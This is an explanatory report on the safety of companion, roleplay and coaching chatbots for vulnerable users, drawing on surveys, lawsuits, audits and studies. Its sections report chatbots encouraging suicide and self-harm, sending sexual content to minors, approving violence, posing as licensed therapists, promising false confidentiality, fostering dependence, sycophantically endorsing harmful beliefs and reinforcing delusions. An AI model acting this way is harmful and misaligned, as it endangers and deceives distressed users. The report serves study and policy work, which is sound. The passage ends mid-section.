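# Safety of AI companion, roleplay and coaching chatbots for vulnerable users, and the problems their customers report

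## What are companion, roleplay and coaching chatbots, and who is vulnerable to them?

Companion, roleplay and coaching chatbots are programs that people have ongoing, personal conversations with, mostly by typing but increasingly by voice. They run on large language models, the technology behind general assistants such as ChatGPT. People use them for company, romance, interactive fiction, or help with mood, diet and work. Some users are children, and some are lonely, ill or suicidal. Public concern dates largely from 2024, when the family of a 14-year-old American boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, a service where he had been talking with a fictional character.

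Four kinds of evidence about harm are easily confused: allegations in lawsuits, users' and families' accounts of their own experience, company estimates based on data that nobody else can see, and controlled studies, which compare what happens under different conditions. Surveys collect self-reported accounts on a large scale, so they are useful for learning how many people say they do something but are poor evidence of how it affected them.

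### Three kinds of product, and the assistant that turns into one

A companion chatbot is one that a company offers, or a user treats, as a continuing friend, partner or confidant. Replika is the clearest example. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen, quotes the first words of Replika's website: "The AI companion who cares."

A roleplay chatbot speaks as a character, often one that another user wrote. The best-known service, Character.AI, has claimed 20 million monthly users, according to Claypool. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes users browsing characters made by other people, including romantic partners, fictional heroes, mentors and therapists, or making their own by specifying a name, a personality and some rules of behaviour.

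A coaching chatbot guides a user towards a personal goal, such as better mood, diet or habits, whether or not it claims to give therapy. Google's assistant Gemini offers a mild example, a "career coach" among its custom helpers, called Gems. A "therapist" character on Character.AI is both a coaching and a roleplay chatbot. General assistants and companions overlap just as much. xAI's assistant Grok, for example, offers paying subscribers animated characters, one of which, Ani, begins by promising to take care of the user.

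People can also come to treat a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, as a companion. Claypool recounts that when OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o in August 2025, ChatGPT users who had grown attached to it protested so strongly that the company restored access for paying users. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, cites figures that support this. In a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 79% had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was their preferred one (78%). The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship.

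From this, JCOTS concluded that lawmakers gain nothing by treating "AI companions" as a separate class. That goes a little too far, because JCOTS's own evidence includes a test in which general assistants handled teenagers' mental-health emergencies far better than companion apps did. The label may still help predict how a product will behave, even though it is a poor guide to which products people use.

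### What happens between a message and a reply

Suppose a user types that she has failed an exam. The app passes her message to a language model, which has learned from a large amount of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. The model itself has no name, no past and no record of her, so the app supplies these each time she sends a message.

On most services, the chatbot's persona is a written instruction placed ahead of the conversation. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how little this takes. The researchers built a working imitation of Character.AI by copying the names, descriptions and opening lines of 500 popular characters from a public directory. They had one OpenAI model write backstories and typical scenes, then ran the characters on another, GPT-4.1. Of 102 people who had used such apps before, 93 rated the imitation at least as good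 as they expected. A company can instead train the persona into the model itself, which keeps the character more consistent but needs too much data and computing power for a service where anyone can invent a character in minutes.

The app also gives the chatbot a memory. It stores earlier messages and facts about the user, searches them for anything relevant to the new message, and adds what it finds to the text that the model will read. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If the chatbot asks next week how the resit went, the app has just looked up the exam, though to the user it seems that someone remembered.

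Developers cannot know in advance what a model will write, because it draws each reply from a range of probable ones. Many apps therefore add a content filter that uses a classifier, a program that automatically labels messages, for example as sexual or as showing signs of suicidal intent. Depending on the label, the app can block a reply, replace it or show a helpline number. The person who wrote the character normally has no control over the filter.

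The last part is the business model, which depends on subscriptions, users' attention, or both. Claypool argues that this pushes companies to maximise the number of users, the time they spend and the private information they divulge, and cites average use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes a day, 18 more than TikTok. Claypool writes as an advocate, though, and the incentive does not prove how any given company acted. The same report cites the analytics firm Appfigures, which counted 337 companion apps earning money worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025, with projected revenue for that year of just over $120 million. That averages about $360,000 an app, but a few big apps take much of it, so the typical app must earn far less. A company with so little revenue seems unlikely to pay for a clinical safety team.

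### Who is responsible for what, and who is a customer

At least four parties can shape a single chatbot reply. The model maker trains the language model. The app maker chooses that model, sets the filter and the price, and decides what the chatbot remembers. The character's creator writes its personality, and the user steers the conversation. If the user is a child, a parent often has to deal with the result, and may own the phone and pay the bill without having seen any of the conversation.

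The imitation that Deng and colleagues built involved OpenAI, a university research team, and strangers on the internet. If one of its characters had encouraged a user to stop eating, the fault might have been in the model's training, a missing filter, or a line of the character's backstory, and the user would have had no way to tell which.

The word "customer" covers anyone a company serves: a user, a parent acting for one, or a business that builds its own app on the company's model. An app maker therefore has customers of its own and is also a customer of the model maker. A customer-reported safety issue is a harm or dangerous reply that a customer tells a company about, rather than one the company's own monitoring finds. When an app is built on another company's model, a user's report may have to go to the app maker and then to the model maker before it reaches anyone who can retrain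 the model.

Many children who have a problem with a chatbot don't tell an adult. In *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by Common Sense Media, a US charity that studies children and media, 17% of the 823 children who had used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Of those, 33% had told a trusted adult, 53% had not, and the rest preferred not to say. Parents are also poorly placed to notice such problems themselves. For *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed one teenager and one parent in each of 1,458 American households for the Pew Research Center. They found that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots, while 51% of the parents thought that their teenager did and 28% were unsure. Only 18% of the parents would be comfortable with their child getting emotional support from one.

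### Vulnerable by group, and vulnerable for now

A vulnerable user is one more likely than most to be harmed by a bad reply, because of age, mental illness, a current crisis, isolation or dependence on the chatbot. A company could in principle identify users by age or lasting mental illness when they sign up, but crises, isolation and dependence come and go.

The British charity Internet Matters, whose survey Claypool cites, found that 12% of children who used AI companions did so because they had nobody else to speak to. Among children with disabilities, special education plans or a need for professional support, the figure was 23%. According to a Harvard business case, Replika's internal research showed that its heavy users tended to be people struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma, terminal illness, divorce or the loss of a job. The company considered turning Replika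 into a mental-health app but decided against it. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the risks of catering to "people on the edge," though by the company's own account such people were already using Replika.

Sorting users by group, however, misses many other vulnerable people. Deng and colleagues studied 102 adults, excluding anyone with a serious current mental-health condition or in psychiatric treatment. Even so, the participants' answers to questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety fell into one healthy profile and three vulnerable ones. The usual checks, an age limit and a question about diagnosis, would have missed everyone in the vulnerable groups. Over a week of chatbot use and a week without, the healthy group stayed fairly steady, while the others felt some relief during use, followed by less stable moods and, in some cases, worse depression. The study had no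 comparison group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused these changes.

Users can also become vulnerable after they start using a chatbot. JCOTS cites a six-month interview study whose participants often went through what its researchers called "relational drift", in which they came for help with a task, the conversations grew intimate, and some ended up dependent, isolated or grieving. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, or what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. But even one such case is enough reason for a definition of vulnerable users to include people who become vulnerable after sign-up. For example, a healthy adult who opens an account for help with spreadsheets may go through a divorce months later and start confiding in the chatbot every night, and the information the company collected at sign-up will then be out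 of date.

### How many people use them, and for what

Published figures for American teenagers range from 12% to 72%, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. The highest comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), an earlier Common Sense Media survey, which first defined AI companions for respondents as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want." It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples and added that ChatGPT or Claude could count if people used them as companions. A teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day could fairly answer yes. Education Week (2025) reported that Robb wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with the language models that power them, though the number would probably still be large. For adults, the newest survey is *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues,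 2026), also for Pew.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | 72% ever; 52% at least a few times a month; 13% daily |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" | Casual conversation 16%; emotional support or advice 12% |
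| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | "How often do you use AI for...?" (put to the 1,032 who use AI) | Discussing feelings or personal problems: 37% of AI users ever; 13% at least weekly |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" | Emotional support or advice 10%; companionship 4%; diet and fitness information 20% |

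When Robb and Mann asked how teenagers used or viewed companions, 12% of the whole sample chose emotional or mental-health support, the same share that Pew found with different wording and a different sample. About one teenager in eight is therefore the best-supported figure for emotional use in 2025, while the 72% figure is a much looser measure. Robb and Mann also found that 9% chose friend or best friend, 8% chose romance or flirtation, and 46% thought of companions as a tool or program.

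It is unclear whether use has grown since then, because the 2026 survey of children did not repeat the question. Its 37% figure is equivalent to roughly 32% of all children aged 9 to 17, but "discussing your feelings or personal problems" is broader than seeking support, and the figure includes children who did so only once. Only 5% of children said they would go to a chatbot first with such problems. The share was higher among the children who matter most here, at 14% of those who often felt lonely and 16% of those who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten, compared with 2% of the happiest. A Center for Democracy and Technology survey that Claypool cites used even broader wording, and 42% of students said they *or a friend* used AI for mental-health support, as a friend or to escape real life. Many of those students could have been referring to the same heavy user.

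Among adults, emotional use of chatbots is concentrated in the young. One in five adults under 30 use them this way, according to Gottfried and colleagues. JCOTS reports that 14% of all adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, apparently by adding Pew's 10% and 4%. Since one person could say yes to both, the true share is between 10% and 14%. Only 3% of adults use Character.AI.

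Even among Character.AI users, the share who appear to seek companionship depends on how the question is asked. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adult American users, and 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. When the same people described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Some of them were surely describing a role in a story, such as the boyfriend in a romance they were writing, and neither the survey answers nor the chat logs are enough to fully separate the fiction from the attachment.

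## What kinds of harm have users and families reported?

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, is the largest attempt to sort what companion chatbots do wrong. (This is a different Zhang from the one whose team surveyed Character.AI users.) It uses screenshots from r/replika, a Reddit forum where Replika users often post conversations that amused, moved or upset them. The team downloaded everything public on the forum from March 2017 to March 2023, used software to read the text in the images, and assigned the words on the left to Replika and those on the right to the user. This produced 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 people.

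Two of the researchers then read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and listed 13 harmful behaviours in six categories. They counted a behaviour as harmful if the user reported harm or distress, or if it could plausibly lead to harm. By that standard, 454 of the excerpts (23%) contained harmful behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the other 33,390, which brought the total to 10,371 (29% of all the excerpts). The difference between 23% and 29% is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o probably applied the definitions more loosely than the researchers did. At the researchers' rate, the total would be about 8,000.

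| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial acts such as simulated theft (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard for the user's feelings (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), "infidelity" (3%) |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | Errors of fact, and claims to have a body or human feelings |
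| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults (6.4%), prejudiced opinions (3%) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or making light of drug and alcohol use (4.5%), or of self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claims or hints that the chatbot is watching the user |

These percentages are shares of the harmful excerpts, so the 304 about self-harm and suicide make up 2.9% of those but under 1% of all the excerpts. Neither figure is a rate among Replika's users, because people chose which conversations to post, so the categories are best used as a list of things that have happened at least once. The forum had about 79,000 members in 2024, while the app had more than 10 million users. A popular game on the forum was to hand the chatbot a virtual weapon and see what it did, which must have inflated the count of antisocial acts. Selection could also hide harm,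 since someone who took a dangerous reply seriously may never have posted it. The excerpts also stop in March 2023, so they come from older models than the ones people talk to now.

Zhang and colleagues also describe four roles a chatbot can play, depending on who started the harmful behaviour and whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged it. A *perpetrator* starts the behaviour and carries it out, for example by insulting a user unprompted. An *instigator* brings up something harmful and makes it sound normal, as when Replika began talking about how cool it was to smoke. A *facilitator* helps with something the user started. When one user wanted to drink heavily, Replika replied that it would be a pleasure to help. An *enabler* approves of what the user has started, or lets it pass. When another user said they planned to die the next day, the reply included "just do your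 best".

The roles are meant to help assign responsibility. The researchers would hold developers most responsible when the chatbot is a perpetrator. When it is a facilitator or enabler, they would blame the company's missing safeguards. But users choose where a screenshot begins, so an insult that looks unprovoked may follow ten minutes in which the user asked the character to be cruel.

Screenshots are also limited because they show what a chatbot wrote but not most of the effects of a long attachment. The same researchers proposed the term "relational harm" for damage to a user's relationships with other people, or to the ability to form them, but they could not measure it. Seven kinds of harm recur in lawsuits, testimony, journalism and tests, and a single conversation can reveal much more about some than others.

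| Harm | What one conversation can show | What appears only over months |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | A reply that encourages it or ignores a warning | Withdrawal from people who might have helped |
| Sexual content | The content, and whether the user had refused it | A gradual move from friendship to sex |
| Eating disorders | Advice to lose weight | A habit that daily conversations keep going |
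| Violence towards others | Approval of an attack | A growing grievance |
| Posing as a therapist or doctor | A false claim to be qualified | Treatment delayed or abandoned |
| Delusions | Agreement with a false belief | The belief spreading through the user's life |
| Dependence and isolation | Very little | Nearly all of it |

### Suicide and self-harm

The best-known death is that of Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose family sued Character.AI in 2024. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), his mother's statement to a US Senate subcommittee, describes his death and attaches a court order that sets out the family's allegations. Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. On 23 February 2024 his parents, worried about his mental health and behaviour, took away his phone, planning to keep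 it until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and promised the character that he would come home to her. The character asked him to do so as soon as possible. He asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and the character replied, "please do my sweet king". Moments later he fatally injured himself.

The judge accepted this account only to decide whether the case could go ahead, and most of it did. The family's complaint quotes the messages, so what they said is easier to establish than what they meant or caused. That last exchange doesn't mention death, so a classifier for suicidal language, or a stranger who read only that page, might well not have flagged it. It reads very differently alongside an earlier conversation, in which Sewell told the same character that his world was cruel but that he would "keep living and trying to get back to you".

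Garcia says that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot did not tell him that he was talking to a machine and needed human help. Tech Justice Law, which represents the parents, alleges that the chatbot repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide. Outsiders cannot fully check either claim. Even Garcia had not seen everything her son wrote in his last minutes as of September 2025. She said Character.AI was treating those messages as trade secrets.

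In *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), a second mother told the same hearing that Character.AI chatbots had encouraged her autistic teenage son to injure himself, blamed his parents and persuaded him not to seek help. She said he injured himself in front of his family and was living in a residential treatment centre by the time of the hearing. Her account, too, is an allegation from one side of a lawsuit. Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI quotes more conversations with young users.

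### Sexual content sent to children, and unwanted advances to adults

Both families also allege sexual abuse. The order in the Setzer case quotes a sexual scene between Sewell and a second *Game of Thrones* character, and A.F. says her son received sexual messages, some with incest themes. Her lawsuit also accuses Character.AI of exposing another plaintiff, an 11-year-old girl, to explicit content, according to Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025). That report, written by a psychiatrist and a student, surveys reported harms ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment). Until August 2024, app stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and over.

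A saved conversation is good evidence of these harms because much of the harm is in the messages themselves. It can establish whether a chatbot sent sexual material to a child's account, but not whether the company knew the user's age or how the conversation affected the child.

Adults have complained mostly about Replika. Its maker sold erotic roleplay to adults, but some minors and people who thought of the chatbot as just a friend reported that it made sexual advances and continued after they refused. "They need to be taught about consent," one user wrote. Zhang and colleagues put 1,678 excerpts under sexual misconduct, though that label also covers conversations with underage users and replies that make light of abuse. Analyses of app reviews have also found complaints about unwanted advances. The company removed erotic roleplay in early 2023 and restored it for some users a month later.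 By then, other users were complaining of distress at losing it.

These complaints show why it is hard to judge a reply by its words alone. One customer had paid for the same message that another experienced as harassment. The difference was whether the user had agreed to it, and the chatbot apparently kept poor track of that, even when the user typed "stop".

### Characters that users build for harmful ends

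Some people build dangerous characters on purpose. For the report *Character Flaws*, analysts at Graphika, a company that studies online networks, searched five roleplay services for harmful characters active on 31 January 2025. They also examined the Reddit, 4chan and Discord communities where people trade advice on building such characters.

Graphika's best-known figure, which people often misreport, is its count of over 10,000 characters that were labelled as sexualised minors or offered roleplay involving them. Almost all were on one service, Chub AI, where Graphika found 7,140 labelled as sexualised girls and around 4,000 labelled as underage characters in abusive scenarios. The other four services had just over 100. Graphika gave no total for characters that promote eating disorders or self-harm, and found no more than 50 violent extremist characters on any one service. Yet the title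 of *Incident 975* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives at least 10,000 as the number of chatbots promoting "Eating Disorders, Self-Harm, and Sexualized Minors". The entry is therefore not a reliable source for the number of anorexia coaches, which nobody has counted.

The figure also concerns a different danger from the one in the lawsuits. The characters are childlike, but the people who seek them out may be adults. Graphika worries that such roleplay can lead users towards illegal material.

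The analysts described types of eating disorder character but did not count them. "Buddies" claim to share the user's illness. When an analyst claimed to be fasting, one replied that it was fasting too. "Coaches" demand ever stricter behaviour and belittle the user for failing. A third type insults users on request. Its users call these insults "meanspo", short for "mean inspiration". One character of this type had logged more than 15,000 chats, although one person can start many.

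In late 2024, journalists at Futurism, a technology news site, posed as a 16-year-old of healthy weight on Character.AI, and a chatbot told them that this weight was too high. The test showed that a child could receive such replies, which is serious for a service popular with teenagers, but it did not document harm to a real user.

Customer reports are likely to miss much of this harm, because users who asked for a cruel coach have little reason to report its cruelty. The people who make and share these characters mostly belong to eating-disorder communities that existed on X and Tumblr long before chatbots, and Graphika thinks the characters help them feel less alone. But other users may find the characters by accident, because some are presented as recovery guides, according to Psychiatric Times.

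### Tessa and other coaching chatbots

A coaching chatbot can give harmful diet advice even when everyone involved means well. Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, offered by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built and tested Tessa as a rule-based program, which could only choose among replies people had written in advance. She and her colleagues thought AI was not ready for patients with eating disorders. The company Cass ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge.

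In a 2022 system upgrade, Cass added a feature that let Tessa compose new answers. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would never have agreed.

Complaints about Tessa came in three rounds. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, took screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. NEDA passed them on, and Cass quickly removed the wording. Rauws said the wording was from one of the pre-written replies, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA reported another answer that broke its guidelines, this time from the new feature, but Thompson did not know which event Rauws meant.

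Only the third complaint became public. In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon gave her weight-loss tips, including targets and calorie limits. She posted about it and sent NEDA screenshots, and the charity took Tessa down less than 24 hours later. According to Fortune (2023), Maxwell said that all of Tessa's suggestions were things that had helped bring on her own eating disorder.

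The timing made matters worse because NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and had told the volunteers there that it would pivot to Tessa. Thompson later said that the charity had conflated two separate decisions and never meant the chatbot to replace human contact. Tessa was withdrawn "almost immediately" after that announcement, as a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) notes, but the first known complaint had come seven months earlier. Each earlier complaint seems to have led NEDA to fix one answer, and nobody appears to have asked whether the program as a whole was still the one the psychologists had tested.

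The evidence of what Tessa wrote is unusually good because there were screenshots, which the charity did not dispute. There is less evidence that the advice injured anyone. Maxwell and Ostroff were professionals in the field who were trying the chatbot out, and neither reported a relapse. Nobody knows how many patients received similar advice and followed it. Maxwell pointed out that most people would find the tips harmless. The danger came from the reader's illness, so a general test for "toxic" replies could easily miss it.

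Newer coaching products have had similar problems. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, researchers posing as 13-year-olds tested Wysa, a mental-health app with 6 million users that accepts children from 13. The app played adult sexual games with them and celebrated eating-disorder behaviour, and they rated its risk "Unacceptable". Diet advice from general assistants could make existing eating disorders worse, according to *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. So many adults ask chatbots about diet that even a rare problem could affect many people.

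### Violence towards others

A.F.'s case also contains the most widely quoted example of a chatbot approving of violence. Her son, then 17, had been complaining about limits on his screen time. According to her testimony, a chatbot told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response. In the introduction to her lawsuit, the phrase is "a reasonable response", and a later heading says that Character.AI "encouraged" him to murder them. These are three different accusations, all from the same side and apparently about the same exchange. Calling a terrible act understandable is different from recommending it. The difference may not matter much when the listener is an angry teenager, but a court would have to consider it.

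He did not try to kill them, but his mother says he attacked her and bit her hand when she took his phone to look for clues, before she knew what was on it. The harms are hard to separate, because taking away a dependent teenager's phone can set off a fight regardless of what a chatbot has said about parents.

A Psychiatric Times survey lists two further cases. In one, a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness came to believe that his chatbot companion had been "killed", and police shot him after he turned violent at home. In the other, Replika encouraged a plan to kill the Queen. The survey describes the exchange as a test of the chatbot, but the BBC article it cites is about a man who really wanted to kill her.

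### Characters that pose as therapists or doctors

One of the characters Sewell Setzer talked to presented itself as a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment). Such characters were still easy to find two years later. For *No license required*, a report for two American consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) picked five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI and held a long conversation with each, posing as a patient who was taking an antidepressant and disliked it.

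At first the characters advised against stopping the medicine abruptly. As the conversations went on, two of them began to support a gradual withdrawal supervised by the chatbot, and wrote the patient a personal plan for it. One encouraged the patient to follow the plan instead of the doctor. All five claimed that the conversation was confidential, and one added, "That's a promise." But the company's terms allow it to share user data with third parties. The terms also forbid characters that give medical advice.

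Five conversations with one invented patient are not enough to estimate a failure rate, and both groups campaign for stricter rules. But the conversations were long enough to reveal failures that a single-question test would have missed, because all five characters gave sound answers about medicine at first.

The false credentials may do harm of their own, because a user who believes that a professional is answering has less reason to look for a real one. That harm would come later, when the user doesn't make an appointment, so the conversation would not show it.

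### Delusions that grow in conversation

Several people have described slowly losing touch with reality while talking to a general-purpose assistant. In one case, reported by the New York Times and summarised in Psychiatric Times, a man with no history of mental illness became convinced he was living in a false world, as in the film *The Matrix*. He followed the chatbot's instructions to have as little contact as possible with friends and family. He became suspicious only when it assured him he could bend reality.

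When he confronted the chatbot, it replied that it had manipulated him and 12 other people, and it urged him to expose OpenAI. The confession is worthless as evidence because the model had no record of anyone else's conversations, and a dramatic confession is a likely continuation after an accusation of manipulation. The chatbot seems to have been continuing the story it had already been telling him.

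His account is self-reported and reached the journal through a newspaper. The survey describes its whole collection as "necessarily anecdotal", since nobody was monitoring such harms systematically. The Human Line Project, a support group, has since received another 185 accounts. As with the therapist characters, the length of the conversation seems to matter. A single reply that agrees with an odd idea looks like politeness or fiction. Only a series of conversations shows that the user has come to believe the idea, connects everything else they talk about to it, and has stopped seeing their friends.

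### Dependence and isolation

Users can become dependent on a chatbot even when each message is harmless. Nobody would report a single "I missed you". Zhang and colleagues found a few messages that are troubling on their own, including one in which Replika told a user to leave work early to spend more time with it, and others that expressed jealousy of the user's human relationships. One such message does little, but repeated messages may harm someone who has come to care what the chatbot "wants".

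Reports of this harm therefore describe changes in the user's life more than the chatbot's messages. Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025) describes a paper by Harvard business and law professors, who warn that emotional wellness apps let users form worrying attachments to chatbots and that regulators give this too little attention. These apps promise to improve the user's mood, so a company may see a customer who feels better after every session as a success, even if that customer cannot do without the next one.

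The ten months before Sewell Setzer's death are the most detailed example, again as his family alleges them. Within a couple of months of downloading Character.AI, he was spending more time alone in his room, and he left his school's junior basketball team. He subscribed for $9.99 a month, and his schoolwork got worse. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character, that he felt he had fallen in love, and that when they were apart both of them "get really depressed and go crazy". The journal is valuable evidence because he wrote it himself, before any lawsuit. It doesn't establish that the chatbot made him withdraw, because he might have already been withdrawing and turned to the chatbot for company.

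His parents sent him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause. No one person had enough information to see what was happening. The company had the conversations, his parents could see that he had given up basketball, the therapist knew his symptoms, and his journal was in his room.

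## Why do these chatbots respond badly to people in distress?

Many chatbots respond well to a plain statement of distress at the start of a conversation. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a simulated 13-year-old girl wrote that everyone would be better off without her. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, general assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic, both asked whether she was thinking of hurting herself. Replies tend to get worse when other influences compete with that response. These may include training that favours agreement, an instruction to stay in character, a long history with the user, or a product designed to keep people talking.

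### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. It comes partly from a late stage of training, in which people compare pairs of replies and the developer adjusts the model to write more like the ones they prefer. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the model can learn to agree with them as well as to help them. OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 after criticism that it flattered users, but milder sycophancy is normal.

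Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford measured sycophancy in 11 leading AI systems for a study published in *Science* in March 2026. All of the systems were sycophantic to some degree, Fortune (2026) reported. The team compared the systems' answers to requests for advice with people's answers. Some of the requests were based on posts to a Reddit community whose members judge personal disputes. According to Stanford University (2026), the systems endorsed the user's position 49% more often than humans did, so if people sided with 40 users out of 100, the chatbots would side with about 60. When the user described harmful behaviour, the systems endorsed it 47% of the time.

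More than 2,400 people then talked with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. About 800 of them discussed a conflict from their own lives and afterwards wrote a letter to the other person. Those who received validating replies were less likely to apologise, admit fault or try to repair the relationship, as Fortune also reported. Jurafsky said people often recognised the flattery and were affected anyway.

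The experiment covered everyday quarrels, and nobody in it was in crisis. But a suicidal person's message often contains a claim that a good friend would dispute, for example that nobody would miss them. A model that tends to endorse whatever the user believes may agree with that claim when it should dispute it.

The warmth that companies sell may make these responses worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models became less accurate and more sycophantic, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. This happened even though the researchers, in their instructions for a warmer style, asked for caring, personal language and reassurance without changing any facts.

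### Staying in character

A roleplay chatbot has instructions to keep its character's goals and beliefs throughout a conversation. Deng and colleagues argue that a consistent persona should never take priority over the user's safety. This is hard to build because the instruction to stay in character produces both good and bad scenes.

Liao and colleagues, at a Singaporean government agency and the research group FAR.AI, provide the best comparison. They drew on research into suicide to create six simulated users aged 13 to 68, and had an AI model write the users' messages. The user had suicidal thoughts but no plan in half of the conversations, and had a plan in the rest. Each conversation ran for 20 turns. A second model, GPT-5.4, marked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user or endorsing a harmful belief. The researchers call these marks red flags, and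 one reply could receive several.

Three of the chatbots were Character.AI characters running on the same underlying model, so differences between them come mainly from the persona. The persona changed the type of harm more than the amount, and the friendly character was not safer overall. When users had no plan, the "Bully Cheerleader" shamed them 4.6 times per conversation and the "Best Friend" almost never did. The "Therapist" endorsed harmful beliefs most often, at 3.6 times per conversation, compared with 1.9 for the friend and 1.4 for the bully. When users had a plan, the friend had the most red flags overall (21.2 per conversation), followed by the bully (19.7) and the therapist (17.9).

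Many of the friend character's worst replies read like passages from a novel. When a simulated widow described her preparations to die, the character narrated her thoughts back to her in literary prose and called the preparations "loving" and "practical". In another conversation, Character.AI's content filter did not activate until turn 18, long after the user had begun describing a plan, and the character resumed the scene in the next turn.

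A model can make the same mistake without any persona. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues sent messages from a deluded user to five models, including xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok seemed to respond to a message's genre instead of the danger in it. When the user said that his reflection was a malevolent entity, Grok agreed and prescribed a ritual involving an iron nail and a psalm recited backwards. When he declared his love in plain terms, Grok answered that it had no emotions. But when the researchers added a name for the chatbot and some shared history to the same declaration, Grok wrote, "I choose you back." This last comparison was an informal check, but it suggests that a few details can be enough to make Grok respond as if it were in a story.

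An invented example shows why this is hard to fix. For three weeks a man has been writing a war story with a chatbot character called Captain Ilse, in which he plays a sentry who has held a mountain pass alone all winter. One night the sentry says that he is tired and wants to lay it all down. The captain answers that he has carried it long enough, that nobody will think less of him, and that he may go. This is a good reply, because the sentry has earned his rest and a helpline number would ruin the scene.

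A month later the man has lost his job and has barely slept for days. He opens the app and types the same sentence, but this time he is talking about his own life. The model still has the instruction to be Captain Ilse and the same story above the new message, so its most likely reply is much the same. The captain again tells him that he may go, but this now gives him permission to die, and he may not have confided in anyone else.

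The only clue was a message he had written outside the story ten minutes earlier, saying that he had been fired and saw no point in looking for anything else. A friend would connect the two messages, but a classifier that reads one message at a time cannot, and a model instructed to stay in character may treat the firing as part of the plot. The safer reply is to leave the story for one line and ask whether he means the sentry or himself. If he was only writing fiction, the interruption takes a few seconds. The last messages between Sewell Setzer and his chatbot, as his family quotes them, were similarly ambiguous.

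### The weight of a long history

A model bases each reply on all the text it is given, including its own earlier replies. It picks up patterns from that text. This is called in-context learning, and it lets a chatbot adopt a user's vocabulary and tone within a few exchanges. The first version of ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the start of a conversation. Some current models can take in more than a million tokens (words or parts of words), so assumptions built up over weeks of conversation can shape the next reply.

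Nicholls and colleagues tested how such a history affects a chatbot's replies. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and started keeping a log of evidence for the simulation. The team then gave five models a set of new messages from Lee, preceded by none of this history, the first 50 turns, or all of it. In one message Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication, and in another he proposed cutting off his family. Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours and four protective ones.

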